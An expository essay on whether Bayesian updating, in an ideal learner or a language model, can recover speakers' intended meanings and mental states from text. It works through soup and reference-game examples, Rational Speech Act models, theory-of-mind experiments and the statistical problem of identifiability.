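# Can Bayesian updating recover what speakers mean from their words?

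## The claim, and what an ideal Bayesian learner is

People learn what others think mainly from what they say and write. A speaker's beliefs, wants, perceptions and feelings partly cause their words, so it can seem that a good enough reasoner, with enough text, could work backwards from the words and recover everything that caused them. Bayesian epistemology, the theory of how degrees of belief should change as evidence comes in, lets us state this idea exactly and find out how much of it is true. The question is old in the philosophy of language and mind, but language models, computer programs that learn to predict text, have made it current again because the simplest of them learn only from text.

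Suppose Ann is a guest at dinner, and when her host asks about the soup, she says "the soup is fine". Either she is pleased with it, or she does not care for it and is being polite. Before she answers, the host thinks the two equally likely. The host also knows that pleased guests say "the soup is fine" with probability 0.4, since they often find something warmer to say, and that polite ones say it with probability 0.8.

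Bayes' rule, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century English minister Thomas Bayes, gives the probability of a hypothesis h once the evidence e is in:

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

For "pleased" the top of the fraction is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and for "polite" it is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The bottom is their sum, 0.6, which is the overall probability of hearing the phrase. The probability that Ann is pleased is therefore 1/3, and the probability that she is polite is 2/3. Although her words are mild praise, the host should now think it more likely that she dislikes the soup.

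The probability of a hypothesis before the evidence is its *prior*, here 1/2. The probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true is the *likelihood*, here 0.4 or 0.8. The probability of the hypothesis after the evidence is the *posterior*. The likelihoods come from a *speaker model*, a hypothesis about how people's states of mind and their situations produce what they say. The learner updates on further evidence in the same way, using the old posterior as the new prior. Suppose Ann turns down a second bowl, and that pleased guests do this with probability 0.3 and merely polite ones with probability 0.6, whatever they said before. The odds that she is merely polite then double from 2:1 to 4:1.

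The host's 0.4 and 0.8 did all the work in this calculation, and they came from outside it. Swap them, so that pleased guests use the phrase with probability 0.8 and polite ones with probability 0.4, and the same words from the same woman make it 2/3 likely that she is pleased. Bayes' rule is equally correct both times. It turns a prior and a speaker model into a posterior, and it takes the speaker model as given. Counting how often guests call the soup fine would not help the host to choose between the two models either, because both put the figure at 60 per cent. (Hypotheses that give every possible body of the evidence the same probability are *observationally equivalent*.)

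Researchers who apply Bayes' rule to minds usually get their likelihoods from an assumption about how people act. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) is a typical case. An observer watches a player make a series of moves, simulates many combinations of goals, beliefs and plans that could explain them, and gives each combination a posterior probability. The likelihoods come from a model of planning, in which a move is probable under a goal and a belief if someone who had both would plan to make it.

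An *ideal Bayesian learner* is a reasoner without the host's practical limits. It has a prior over all the hypotheses it considers, updates exactly by Bayes' rule, and never runs short of time or memory. If it is unsure about both the speaker model and Ann, it updates on both together. To predict what comes next, it averages the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities. It cannot come to believe a hypothesis to which its prior gave zero probability, and it has no evidence beyond what it receives. That evidence may be uninformative. If the learner starts with equal weight on the two soup models, the weights stay equal after Ann's answer, because both models predicted her phrase equally well. One model gives a probability of 1/3 that she liked the soup and the other gives 2/3, so the learner's probability is 1/2, the same as before she answered.

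### What there is to recover

The soup case has one unknown with two values, but real speakers have much more in mind. An *internal state* is whatever is in a speaker's mind when speaking, including beliefs, wants, intentions, perceptions and feelings. It includes the speaker's *intended meaning*, which is what the speaker wants to get across with an utterance on a particular occasion. *Sentence meaning* is the meaning the conventions of the language give a sentence, whoever uses it. The philosopher Paul Grice made the distinction between these two kinds of meaning central to the subject in 1957. As *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) stresses, his theory was about what speakers mean on particular occasions, and he hoped to reduce the meaning of words to what speakers mean.

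Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, give an example in which a woman named Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window". The sentence could be about a flying mammal or a piece of sports equipment, and on their account her intention decides which she has asserted. Sita thinks she sees the animal, but everybody else can see that it is a cricket bat. Her listeners naturally take her to have said something true about the cricket bat. Yet Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect that most people would judge what she said to be false, because she meant the animal. If they are right, the most reasonable interpretation an audience can reach may differ from the meaning the speaker intended, even when the audience makes no mistake in its reasoning.

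What a speaker means can differ from what the words conventionally mean, even when the words are unambiguous. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (Cheng and Cotterell, 2026) takes an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein in which a builder shouts "Slab!" to his workmates. The word conventionally means a slab, but the builder means that someone should bring him one. His workmates understand because they have the *context*, which Cheng and Cotterell define as everything other than the current utterance, including who is speaking, where, and what people have said before. The words alone are the *form*. A transcript that reads "Slab!" keeps the form but loses most of what made it an order.

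### The argument, premise by premise

The case for recovery runs as follows.

1. Internal states, together with contexts, cause people's text.
2. The best possible prediction of text must use everything in those causes that makes a difference to the text.
3. An ideal Bayesian learner with enough text reaches the best possible prediction.
4. A learner that must use a cause in order to predict has thereby recovered that cause.
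5. So an ideal Bayesian learner with enough text recovers the internal states behind it.

The argument is not valid without premise 4, which is easy to leave out. Even with premise 4, the conclusion should include the qualification "so far as those states make a difference to text". The strongest version of the claim drops this qualification and covers everything the speaker believed, wanted, perceived and felt.

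Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, gives the most careful statement of the idea behind the first two premises in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), which models a speaker in three steps. A person has beliefs B and desires D, forms an intention I to communicate something with probability p(I | B, D), and then produces an utterance U with probability p(U | I). A collection of text contains only samples of U, so the learner sees only the overall distribution p(U), which sums over every combination of beliefs, desires and intentions that could have led to each utterance.

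Andreas uses a toy encyclopedia to show why anyone who wants to predict U should care about the rest. A third of its authors believe a set of propositions A, a third believe a different set B, and a third believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article is written by one author, who lists propositions they believe. The encyclopedia as a whole is incoherent, but anyone who wants to predict the sixth sentence of an article should work out from the first five which kind of author is writing. Andreas generated 10,000 such articles of ten propositions each and trained a small neural network to predict them, without telling it who wrote what. He then fitted a simple linear readout to the network's internal activity at the fifth token (the unit of text that such a network predicts). The readout identified the author's type in 98 per cent of new articles.

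That is about the best possible score, which is 97.9 per cent if A and B are equally large, share no proposition, and each proposition is one token. Under those conditions, an ideal Bayesian learner errs only when an author who believes everything happens to draw all five propositions from the same side. This happens to one in sixteen of those authors, or one in forty-eight authors overall. In this case, good prediction came with a good estimate of a hidden cause.

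Two features of the experiment limit what it can support. First, the network learned from the text to sort the articles, but Andreas supplied the labels for the groups. He knew the authors' types because he had created them, and he needed that knowledge to fit the readout. Second, he stipulated that authors write what they believe. If the A-believers had written B and the B-believers had written A, the encyclopedia would have been the same. He concludes only that real language models sometimes infer "approximate, partial" representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced a text. In a footnote he adds that real collections also include text shaped by emotion and other states that his model leaves out, text with no particular communicative intention, and the output of automated processes.

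### The shadow and the thoughts

The best-known informal version of the argument comes from the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) disputes the view that a program that learns to predict human text can become no cleverer than the humans who wrote it, arguing that predicting someone can be harder than being that person. Suppose somebody asks you to make up random words, and you effortlessly say "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". A mind that heard the first three words, and had perhaps read your entire social media history as well, would have to know you extraordinarily well to give "mongo" a 20 per cent probability of coming next. Yudkowsky argues that GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI had just released, faces a task of this sort because it has to model "the thoughts in your mind whose shadow is your text output".

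The image of the shadow supports premise 2, that the best prediction must draw on the causes of text. Yudkowsky credits the underlying thought to Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI. But the post, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, is about how hard the task is. Yudkowsky says explicitly that GPT-4 is not at the level of the imagined mind, and he does not claim that text contains enough to determine what anyone was thinking. Later reviewers disputed even the post's comparison between the predictor's task and the task of being human, leaving only the narrower point that prediction keeps rewarding improvement past human ability. A task can reward improvement without limit and still have no perfect solution. Even after reading everything, the imagined mind assigns 80 per cent of its probability to words other than the one that came next.

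Sutskever went further in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that people have thoughts, feelings and ideas, and that all of those "could be deduced from next-token prediction." This is the closest any of these writers comes to the full claim, but he said it in passing while making a different point. He was arguing that a good predictor could guess how an imaginary person of exceptional ability would behave, and he claimed only that this would work "to a pretty decent degree". In a public conversation that NVIDIA reported, he said that the network learns "some representation of the process that produced the text". He called this a projection of the world, and a projection usually has fewer dimensions than the thing it is made from.

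In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Connor Blake asked Yudkowsky how anyone knows that text holds enough information to reconstruct the thoughts behind it. He compared the problem to medical imaging. A CT scan can find a tumour, but its resolution is too low to show which gene has mutated, however skilled the person reading it. The comparison does not prove that text is too coarse, but it rightly puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims the thoughts can be recovered, who must show that different thoughts produce different text.

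*The Limit of Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, comes close to conceding this. Its thesis is that the limit of predicting text is predicting the processes that generated it. If those processes are people, a capable enough model could predict their behaviour to any degree of fidelity, or at least, according to a footnote, to any degree that text can distinguish. The post also acknowledges that much of what people know how to do has never been written down, that all of human writing may be compatible with universes other than the actual one, and that people may have experiences that language does not capture. Whatever text does not represent, even implicitly, remains "underdetermined in the limit of text prediction". *Underdetermination* means that the evidence does not settle which hypothesis is true, although one of them may be. The post still predicts that text prediction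 will lead to superhuman intelligence. This is consistent with its caveats, because a reasoner can be far better than any human at everything that text bears on and still have no way of knowing the rest.

Contradictions between authors don't stop a learner that keeps track of which author it is reading, and they even help it tell the authors apart. The toy encyclopedia was full of such contradictions. This weakens an objection in the comments on *The Limit of Language Models*, where a reader argues that the input is so full of contradictory opinions that a program that learns to imitate it may end up with a model of nonsense.

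### Three things that "recover" can mean

Much of the disagreement depends on what "recover" means. Recovering what lies behind people's words might mean only predicting what they will say. It might instead mean learning the general facts about a language and its speakers, or learning what a particular speaker meant on a particular occasion.

At the dinner table, a host can predict how often guests will call the soup fine from a single number, 60 per cent. The general facts are the meaning of "fine" in English, the share of guests who are pleased (half), and the probability that a guest uses the phrase (0.4 for pleased guests, 0.8 for polite ones). The fact about the occasion is whether Ann likes the soup tonight. A host who swaps the two likelihoods still predicts the phrase perfectly, but wrongly concludes that a guest who says it is probably pleased. Even a host who knows every general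 fact can only give Ann a one in three chance of being pleased when she calls the soup fine. Cheng and Cotterell make the same point about intended meaning in general. Their limits on decoding a speaker's meaning from an utterance alone hold even for a perfect learner trained on infinite data, because more text from other occasions does not restore the context of this one.

AI safety research distinguishes predicting a record from knowing what lies behind it. *Conditioning Predictive Models*, by Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, describes a system that predicts what a security camera pointed at a diamond in a vault will show. In one future the diamond stays where it is. In another, a thief takes it and puts up a screen so that the picture does not change. The correct prediction is the same in both futures, so someone who reads only the prediction cannot tell whether the diamond is still there.

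Hubinger and colleagues treat a language model as a predictor of this kind, whose "camera" is the whole process that turns events in the world into stored text. Such a predictor infers hidden states from what it observes, and its inferences depend on the information it already has. In their example, a model with little information about Evan Hubinger is given text saying that he has left the San Francisco Bay Area, and might infer that he has gone home to his family. A model with the information that he grew up there might instead infer that there has been an earthquake. But information that could not have entered the data cannot reach the model.

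How strong the published arguments look depends on which of these achievements they are about. Yudkowsky's example of a mind that guesses "mongo" is about prediction. Sutskever was talking about what in people produces their behaviour, which is general knowledge about speakers. Andreas discusses the author of a particular document and claims partial success there. None of them argues that text alone reveals everything a particular person had in mind on a particular occasion.

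### Where the premises are weak

The premises face different objections, and an answer to one is often no answer to another.

Premise 1, that internal states cause text, assumes that the speaker was in some definite state that produced the words. Some philosophers hold that certain questions about what a speaker meant have no correct answer (*indeterminacy*). If they are right, no amount of evidence could settle those questions.

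Premise 2 covers only causes that affect the text. If two people could experience red differently but use all their words in the same way, the best prediction of what they say would not depend on that difference.

The problem with premise 3, that the ideal learner reaches the best prediction, is the prior. Convergence theorems require the prior to give the truth a nonzero probability, and they guarantee only success at predicting text. Real reasoners also have limited computation, but that is no objection to a claim about ideal ones.

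Premise 4, which equates using a cause with recovering it, is the most exposed.

- Observationally equivalent speaker models make the same predictions and attribute different states to the speaker, so the best prediction cannot favour either.
- One utterance may carry too little information to single out a meaning, and then the best prediction averages over the meanings that remain.
- The pattern of a word's use among other words may be all that prediction requires, whether or not the learner knows what in the world the word stands for.
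- A choice of words reflects what a speaker wants and also how well the speaker reasons about getting it, and a predictor needs only the combined effect.

A formal result about language models illustrates the general weakness of premise 4. To predict the next token as well as possible, a system needs only a summary of the text so far that keeps everything relevant to what comes next. It does not need the causes of the text. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) shows that such a summary, a finite list of numbers, can be enough for the best prediction, and that a linear fit determines it only up to an invertible transformation. In the soup example, a scale that runs from pleased to polite predicts as well as one that runs from polite to pleased, so something other than the quality of the predictions has to establish which end represents Ann's pleasure.

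## How a listener works out intended meaning with Bayes' rule

People often work out what others mean from very few words. A defender of the claim that Bayesian updating can recover meaning can start from this fact, because an ideal Bayesian learner with the same evidence and assumptions as an ordinary listener should do at least as well.

The usual explanation of how listeners work out intended meaning comes from Grice. He held that they assume a speaker is cooperating and use this assumption to infer what the speaker intends. *Reviving pragmatic theory of theory of mind* summarises his idea as a cooperative principle that underlies everyday conversation and has four maxims: speakers should give as much information as the exchange calls for, say only what they have grounds to believe, keep to the point and be clear.

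*Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation* (Mayn, Loy and Demberg, 2025) gives an example of the maxim about information. Someone asks "Do you have siblings?" and gets the answer "I have a brother". A person with two brothers and a sister could say this truthfully, but a cooperative speaker would have mentioned the others, so the hearer concludes that the speaker has one brother and no other siblings. Linguists call this kind of conclusion, which a speaker conveys without stating it, an *implicature*.

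To use Bayes' rule, the listener has to know how probable the answer "I have a brother" is for each kind of family. Grice's assumption that speakers are cooperative provides these likelihoods. A cooperative speaker with one brother and no other siblings would probably give this answer, while one with more siblings probably wouldn't.

### The Rational Speech Act model

In 2012 Michael Frank and Noah Goodman formalized this reasoning in the Rational Speech Act model. Suppose a blue square, a blue circle and a green square lie on a table. A speaker has one of them in mind and can say only one word: "blue", "green", "square" or "circle".

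The model starts with a *literal listener*, who knows what the words mean but ignores why a speaker chose them. On hearing "blue", this listener rules out the green square and gives each blue object a probability of 1/2. On hearing "circle", the listener gives the blue circle a probability of 1. L₀(o | u) is the probability that the literal listener gives to object o after hearing word u.

The speaker then chooses words according to how well they would inform the literal listener:

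S(u | o) ∝ L₀(o | u)^α

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", and the probabilities of all the words for a given object add up to 1. The exponent α is the speaker's *rationality*. When α is close to 0, the speaker picks almost at random among the true words. As α grows, they come closer to always using the most informative one. Fuller versions of the model also make long or awkward expressions less likely.

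A speaker who means the blue circle can say "blue", which leads the literal listener to give the right object a probability of 1/2, or "circle", which leads the listener to give it a probability of 1. With α = 1 the model leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the speaker says "blue" one time in three. With α = 2 the model squares them, to 1/4 and 1, so the speaker says "blue" one time in five. For a speaker who means the blue square, "blue" and "square" are equally informative, so the speaker uses each half the time whatever α is.

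Finally, a *pragmatic listener* applies Bayes' rule, with this speaker as the source of the likelihoods:

L(o | u) ∝ S(u | o) × P(o)

If the prior P(o) is the same for all three objects, the results after "blue" are as follows.

| Object | Chance of "blue" if α = 1 | Posterior if α = 1 | Chance of "blue" if α = 2 | Posterior if α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 1/2 | 0.60 | 1/2 | 0.71 |
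| Blue circle | 1/3 | 0.40 | 1/5 | 0.29 |
| Green square | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The word "blue" is equally true of both blue objects, but the pragmatic listener still favours the square because a speaker who meant the circle could have used a better word. According to Mayn and colleagues, researchers have applied the same method to hyperbole and metaphor.

The prior in this model represents how likely the speaker is to want to talk about each object, which may be higher for an object that stands out. Suppose a listener assumes α is 1 but, before hearing a word, considers the blue square 5/3 times as likely as each of the other objects. After "blue", the odds in favour of the square are 5/3 × 3/2 = 5/2, which is a probability of 0.71 again. A psychologist who observes this probability therefore cannot tell whether the listener thinks the speaker chooses words carefully or already expected the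 speaker to mean the square.

Asking about the other words would not help the psychologist, since the listener with α = 2 and the listener with the lopsided prior agree about the object after every one of the four. They do disagree about how often they will hear each word. If the first listener's assumptions are right, the speaker says "blue" 23 per cent of the time, and if the second's are right, 32 per cent. So a long enough record of the speaker's words would separate these two sets of assumptions, whereas the two soup models put the same figure on the guests' phrase. (The figure of 5/3 applies if the prior enters only at the last step. In the version that Mayn and colleagues describe, the literal listener uses the prior too, and a ratio of about 1.45 has the same effect.)

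### What the speaker knows

The listener at the table could assume that the speaker saw all three objects, but people in a conversation know different things, and this affects what they can mean. *Theory of mind in utterance interpretation* argues that understanding any utterance involves attributing the full range of mental states to the speaker, including knowledge, belief and emotion as well as intentions.

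Trott and Bergen (2018), in *Individual Differences in Mentalizing Capacity Predict Indirect Request Comprehension*, tested how a speaker's knowledge affects whether readers interpret a remark as a request. They gave 42 people eight short stories that ended in an ambiguous remark, such as a passenger's complaint that it is cold in the car. The reader always knew of an obstacle to the possible request, such as the car's heater being broken. In half of the stories, the reader could infer that the speaker also knew, for example because the speaker was present when the obstacle was revealed. Readers took the remark as a request 76 per cent of the time when the speaker was unaware of the obstacle, and 30 per cent when the speaker was aware. A second group of 78 readers gave nearly the same result, 71 and 29 per cent.

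Readers varied widely in how much they used the speaker's knowledge to interpret the words. In the first group, about one in six always used it, and about one in five ignored it or drew the opposite conclusion from the one it supported. Trott and Bergen separately tested the second group on what the characters in a Hemingway story think and feel, and found that the ability to reason about other minds helped explain the differences. All of these readers, however, learned what the speaker had seen from a story.

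A listener who hasn't been told what a speaker knows may be able to infer it from the speaker's words. If a friend asks for "the cup" when there are two cups in the kitchen, the friend has probably not noticed one of them. Jara-Ettinger and Rubio-Fernandez (2021) studied such inferences in *Quantitative mental state attributions in language understanding*. Participants saw pairs of displays, each with four coloured shapes in a grid, and read a speaker's request for one shape in each display. They knew that one of the four cells was hidden from the speaker, the same one in both displays. They had to work out which shapes the speaker wanted and which cell was hidden, and they showed how sure they were by moving a marker towards a corner of a trackpad.

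The model in the study infers both things at once:

P(t, b | u) ∝ Σᵣ P(u | t, b, r) × P(r) × P(t | b) × P(b)

Here t is the shape the speaker wants, b is what the speaker can see, u is the request, and r is the speaker's tendency to add unnecessary adjectives. The sum covers all possible values of r because the listener does not know how wordy this speaker is.

The figures from Jara-Ettinger and Rubio-Fernandez's first experiment show how much a listener can infer from one missing adjective. Suppose a display has two triangles of different colours and two other shapes, and the speaker asks for "the triangle". A speaker who sees both triangles would say this only by a slip, which has a probability of 0.055 in the model, although the slip could concern either triangle. A speaker who sees only one triangle says it with a probability of roughly 0.43, since the model's speakers add a needless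 colour word a little more than half the time. The request therefore raises the probability that the speaker's blind spot covers a triangle from 1/2 to about 0.8.

Participants' average judgements about the blind spot had a correlation of 0.95 with the model's, where 1 would be a perfect match. To test whether the choice of words mattered, Jara-Ettinger and Rubio-Fernandez built a second, literal model that used only the literal content of the requests and the fact that speakers ask for things they can see. Both models had a correlation of 0.99 for identifying the shapes, but the literal model's correlation for the blind spot was only 0.56. In one trial, the speaker left out a colour word that would have distinguished two shapes. Participants inferred that the speaker could not see the top right cell, while the literal model favoured the bottom cells only because both requested shapes were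 at the top.

This is good evidence that people draw graded conclusions about a speaker's knowledge from the choice of an adjective. But the model matches participants much better as a group than individually. Individual participants' judgements about the blind spot had an average correlation of 0.59 with the model's, compared with 0.35 for the literal model. In a second experiment, participants met the same speaker over several trials and adjusted their inferences to how that speaker tended to use adjectives.

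### Sentences about what someone believes

The same approach works on evidence other than speech. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) models how people attribute mental states to someone they watch moving through a space. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) combines a model of this type with sentences about beliefs.

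Participants watched a player in a maze look for keys, some of them hidden in boxes, to reach one of four gems. One group wrote sentences about what the player believed, such as "The player believes that box 3 is empty". Another group, of 186 people after exclusions, rated how likely some of these sentences were at several points in the player's journey. The main model used a language model to translate each sentence into a statement about the probabilities the player assigned. "The player believes" became a probability of at least 0.75, "might" became 0.20 and "must" became 0.95. The main model then inferred the player's probable goals and beliefs from the route, using a model of planning.

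In one maze, the player walks away from box 3, opens box 2, finds it empty and turns back towards box 3. At first, the participants thought it fairly likely that the player believed box 3 was empty, and the model also gave this a fairly high probability. Both estimates fell when the player turned back. Estimates that the player had initially believed it also fell, but by less, since the player could have started out firmly believing that box 3 was empty or merely thinking box 2 was a better choice.

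Over all 20 mazes, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the average ratings, or 0.81 when the researchers translated the sentences by hand. The correlation was only 0.10 for a version that assumed the player already knew where the keys were, and 0.40 for a version in which the player did not plan ahead. Ying and colleagues chose the probability thresholds to fit the same ratings, which probably inflates the full model's correlation, although they report that it still does better than the other versions even when they choose its parameters to make it do badly. All three versions used Bayes' rule in the same way, so the lower correlations came from changing the assumptions about how minds produce behaviour.

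In this study, the player's route is the evidence about the player's beliefs, and the sentences describing those beliefs come from other people. The result supports reasoning backwards from behaviour to beliefs, but it gives weaker support to the idea that a speaker's own words would be enough.

### Meaning that nobody intended

Listeners can also learn things that the speaker did not intend to convey. Ho, Korman and Griffiths (2019), in *The Computational Structure of Unintentional Meaning*, start with a story in which Paul has just put up new curtains in his bedroom. His best friend Lisa, who does not know that he chose them, says "Those curtains are horrible". She means only that the curtains look bad. Paul, who knows that he chose them, learns that he has bad taste in curtains, or at least that Lisa's reaction suggests he does.

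In their model, a speaker weighs two effects of a remark on the listener's beliefs:

reward = θ₁ × (gain in information) + θ₂ × (change in a belief the listener cares about)

For Lisa, the information is how the curtains look to her, and the belief Paul cares about is that his taste is good. A positive θ₂ means she wants to spare his feelings, and a negative one means she wants to hurt them. She can only weigh effects she foresees. If she does not know that Paul chose the curtains, she expects her remark to have no effect on his opinion of his taste. If she was there when he put them up, she knows the remark will lower that opinion. Paul's confidence in his taste falls by the same amount in both cases, but in the second he has reason to think she meant to insult him.

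Ho and colleagues tested this with 100 people, each of whom read one of ten stories. The stories covered five situations, each in two versions, and the speaker had seen what the listener did in only one of them. As the model predicts, readers thought the listener would feel about equally bad in both versions, but they were more inclined to say that the speaker expected and wanted this when the speaker had seen what the listener did. However, 15 of the 50 people in one condition and 20 of the 50 in the other answered incorrectly when asked whether the speaker knew what the listener had done. Excluding them did not change the pattern of results.

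The curtains case complicates the claim that Bayesian updating can recover what speakers mean. Paul's inference about his taste is reasonable and may well be correct, but Lisa never had that conclusion in mind. To recover what she meant, he has to distinguish between what he can learn from her words and what she thought he would learn, which requires knowing what she had seen.

### Speakers who may not reason well

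Grice's assumption is less safe with some speakers than with others, and Mayn and colleagues asked whether listeners allow for this. Their participants saw three objects and a message. In one example, the objects were a red square, a red triangle and an object that was not red, and the message was "red". The sender could not say "square", so a sender who meant the square had to say "red", while one who meant the triangle could have said "triangle". Participants believed the sender was either another adult or a four-year-old, and they divided 100 points among the objects.

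In the first experiment, 79 people gave the square an average of 71 points when the sender was an adult and 57 when it was a child. The instructions had said the child was playing at sending messages to an alien, and a reviewer suggested that beliefs about aliens might explain the difference. Mayn and colleagues then ran a version with 160 people that dropped the alien and showed a photograph of a child. The effect was smaller but still there, with averages of 71 and 62. A version without the alien or the photograph had produced no clear effect. Mayn and colleagues suspect that merely mentioning a child did not make people imagine how a child would do the task.

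The Rational Speech Act model can represent this doubt with a weight λ, the listener's probability that the sender chooses the best message rather than any true one at random. If λ is 1, the listener should give all 100 points to the square. If λ is 0, a sender who means the square still always sends "red", while one who means the triangle sends it half the time, so the square should get 67 points. The averages for the child are below 67, the lowest value the model allows. Part of the reason is that many people don't reason about the sender at all. Around two in five described their answer as a guess even when the sender was an adult. Mayn and colleagues think that thinking of a child probably also makes people reason less deeply.

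Some of those who did think about the sender got the arithmetic wrong. One participant saw a 25 per cent chance that the child had gone by colour alone, and others seem to have used their doubt about the sender directly as the probability of the triangle. But a sender who picks true messages at random will choose the best one half the time by luck, so someone who sees a 25 per cent chance of such a sender should put only 11 points on the triangle. Beliefs about a speaker's reasoning therefore change how people interpret the speaker in the direction that Bayes' rule requires, but often not by the right amount.

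### What the models start from

The speakers in all of these experiments with words were fictional, and the researchers designed the player's moves in the maze. A high correlation therefore shows that the model and the participants came to similar conclusions, but not that either was right about anyone's state of mind, because there was no real state of mind to compare those conclusions with.

The models also choose from short lists of possibilities. In the blind-spot study, there are four cells the speaker might not see and three visible shapes to ask for, which makes 12 combinations for one display and 36 for a pair. Ying and colleagues built the player's possible beliefs by distributing three equal units of probability over the possible contents of the boxes. This gives 10 beliefs for three possible arrangements and 171,700 for a hundred, even though the beliefs are very coarse. *Understanding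 Epistemic Language with a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, describes the exact calculation as intractable in general. Ho and colleagues point out that everyday conversation may have infinitely many possible histories, while their model has a finite number.

An ideal Bayesian learner can handle long lists, but the speaker model is a more serious problem. Before any inference began, the researchers in each study had decided how a mind produces words or movements. Jara-Ettinger and Rubio-Fernandez used a separate task to measure how often speakers add needless adjectives, but they assumed that speakers otherwise prefer the shortest sufficient description, and they assumed a uniform prior over blind spots. The pragmatic listener at the table was given the meaning of "blue", the list of available words and a value for α before the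 speaker said anything. A learner with only text would have to learn all of these from the text as well.

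## Hypotheses about speakers that predict exactly the same text

More text can help a learner choose between two speaker models only if some text is more probable under one model than under the other. The probability of any remark is the same under both soup models, so even a million remarks would not help the host choose between them.

This follows from Bayes' rule. Write the rule once for a hypothesis h₁ and once for a rival h₂, then divide the first by the second. The term P(e) cancels:

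P(h₁ | e) / P(h₂ | e) = [P(e | h₁) / P(e | h₂)] × [P(h₁) / P(h₂)]

The fraction in square brackets that contains e is the *likelihood ratio*. If h₁ and h₂ are observationally equivalent, this ratio equals 1 for every possible e, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds. This holds for e of any size, from one sentence to everything anyone will ever write.

The learner can still become more confident in both hypotheses. Suppose it gives h₁ a probability of 0.2, h₂ a probability of 0.1 and a third hypothesis the remaining 0.7, and then reads something that the third rules out. The probabilities of h₁ and h₂ rise to 2/3 and 1/3. The learner still considers h₁ twice as likely as h₂, and that preference comes entirely from its prior. (A learner that prefers the simpler of two equivalent hypotheses is also relying on its prior.)

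### What unlimited text can identify

A learner that cannot tell which hypothesis is true may still learn some of what the true one implies. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) gives the standard definition, under which a quantity is *identifiable* if it has the same value in any two observationally equivalent hypotheses. The share of guests who call the soup fine is identifiable because both soup models put it at 60 per cent, but the probability that such a guest is pleased is not, because it differs between the models. Even with unlimited text, the learner can at best find the group of equivalent hypotheses that contains the true one.

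An assumption can then pick out one hypothesis in the group. In an example from Florens and Simoni, the data depend only on the sum of two unknown numbers. If the prior gives zero probability to the numbers being different, both become identifiable, because each must be half the sum. Florens and Simoni call this sort of identification "completely artificial".

Medical researchers have the same problem with imperfect tests. Gustafson (2005), in *On Model Expansion, Model Contraction, Identifiability and Prior Information*, considers two tests for an exposure when nobody knows how accurate either test is. The results fit tests that are usually right, but they fit equally well if the tests are usually wrong and the exposed and unexposed groups are swapped. Researchers rule out the second possibility by assuming that the tests do better than chance. The soup models differ in the same way, but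 the host has no equally safe assumption, because either pleased or polite guests might say "fine" more often.

Even with that assumption, Gustafson's data are not enough. Two tests sort people into four groups whose shares add up to 1, which gives three independent numbers, but there are five unknowns: the share of people exposed and two accuracy rates for each test. Having as many numbers as unknowns doesn't guarantee that the unknowns can be identified either. *What are the limits of posterior distributions arising from nonidentified models* (Gustafson, 2009) describes a larger version with nine of each that researchers have proved is not identifiable.

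Statisticians have long disagreed about how much this matters to a Bayesian. *Bayesian identifiability* (San Martín and González, 2010) quotes Dennis Lindley's 1971 remark that "unidentifiability causes no real difficulty in the Bayesian approach". Lindley had a point, because a prior whose probabilities add up to 1 always yields a posterior. But Joseph Kadane pointed out a few years later that identification is a property of the likelihood, and so is the same for Bayesians as for everyone else. The two remarks are compatible, because Bayes' rule can return an answer to which the evidence contributed little. *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models* (Poirier, 1998) concludes that there is "no Bayesian free lunch", since the data in such a model are always uninformative about some quantities. Twenty years later, *Identifiability of structural characteristics* (San Martín, 2018) still described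 the role of identification in Bayesian statistics as debatable.

### Rare imagery or rare mentions

Suppose that a share *a* of people have vivid mental imagery and the rest have none, as people with aphantasia report. Each person with imagery has a probability *b* of ever mentioning it in writing. The others never mention it, and nothing else that anyone writes depends on whether they have it. The share of writers who mention imagery is then *a* × *b*. Suppose unlimited text shows that this share is 0.12.

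| Share with imagery (*a*) | Chance that they mention it (*b*) | Share of writers who mention it | Chance that a writer who never mentions imagery has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 1 |

All four rows fit the text perfectly, as does any other pair of values whose product is 0.12. But if someone has never written about imagery, the probability that they have it ranges from 0 to 1, depending on the row.

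The text does rule out values of *a* below 0.12, because *b* would then have to be more than 1, which is impossible. Unlimited text would therefore narrow *a* to the range from 0.12 to 1, its *identification region*, but not to a single value, so *a* is *partially identified*. If 90 per cent of writers mentioned imagery, the region would be narrower, from 0.9 to 1, which would be precise enough for most purposes.

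Some statisticians would report only the region, which is all that unlimited data can reveal. Gustafson (2011), in *Bayesian Inference in Partially Identified Models*, cites the economist Charles Manski among those who take a non-Bayesian approach to such problems. A Bayesian also says how probable the values inside the region are, and needs a source for those probabilities.

To see what the source is, let φ stand for the part of a model that the data identify and ψ for the part that they do not. Here φ is the product *ab* and ψ is *a*. Once φ is fixed, changing ψ makes no difference to the probability of the data, so p(data | φ, ψ) = p(data | φ). Bayes' rule for ψ, with φ held fixed, then gives

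p(ψ | φ, data) = p(data | φ, ψ) × p(ψ | φ) / p(data | φ) = p(ψ | φ)

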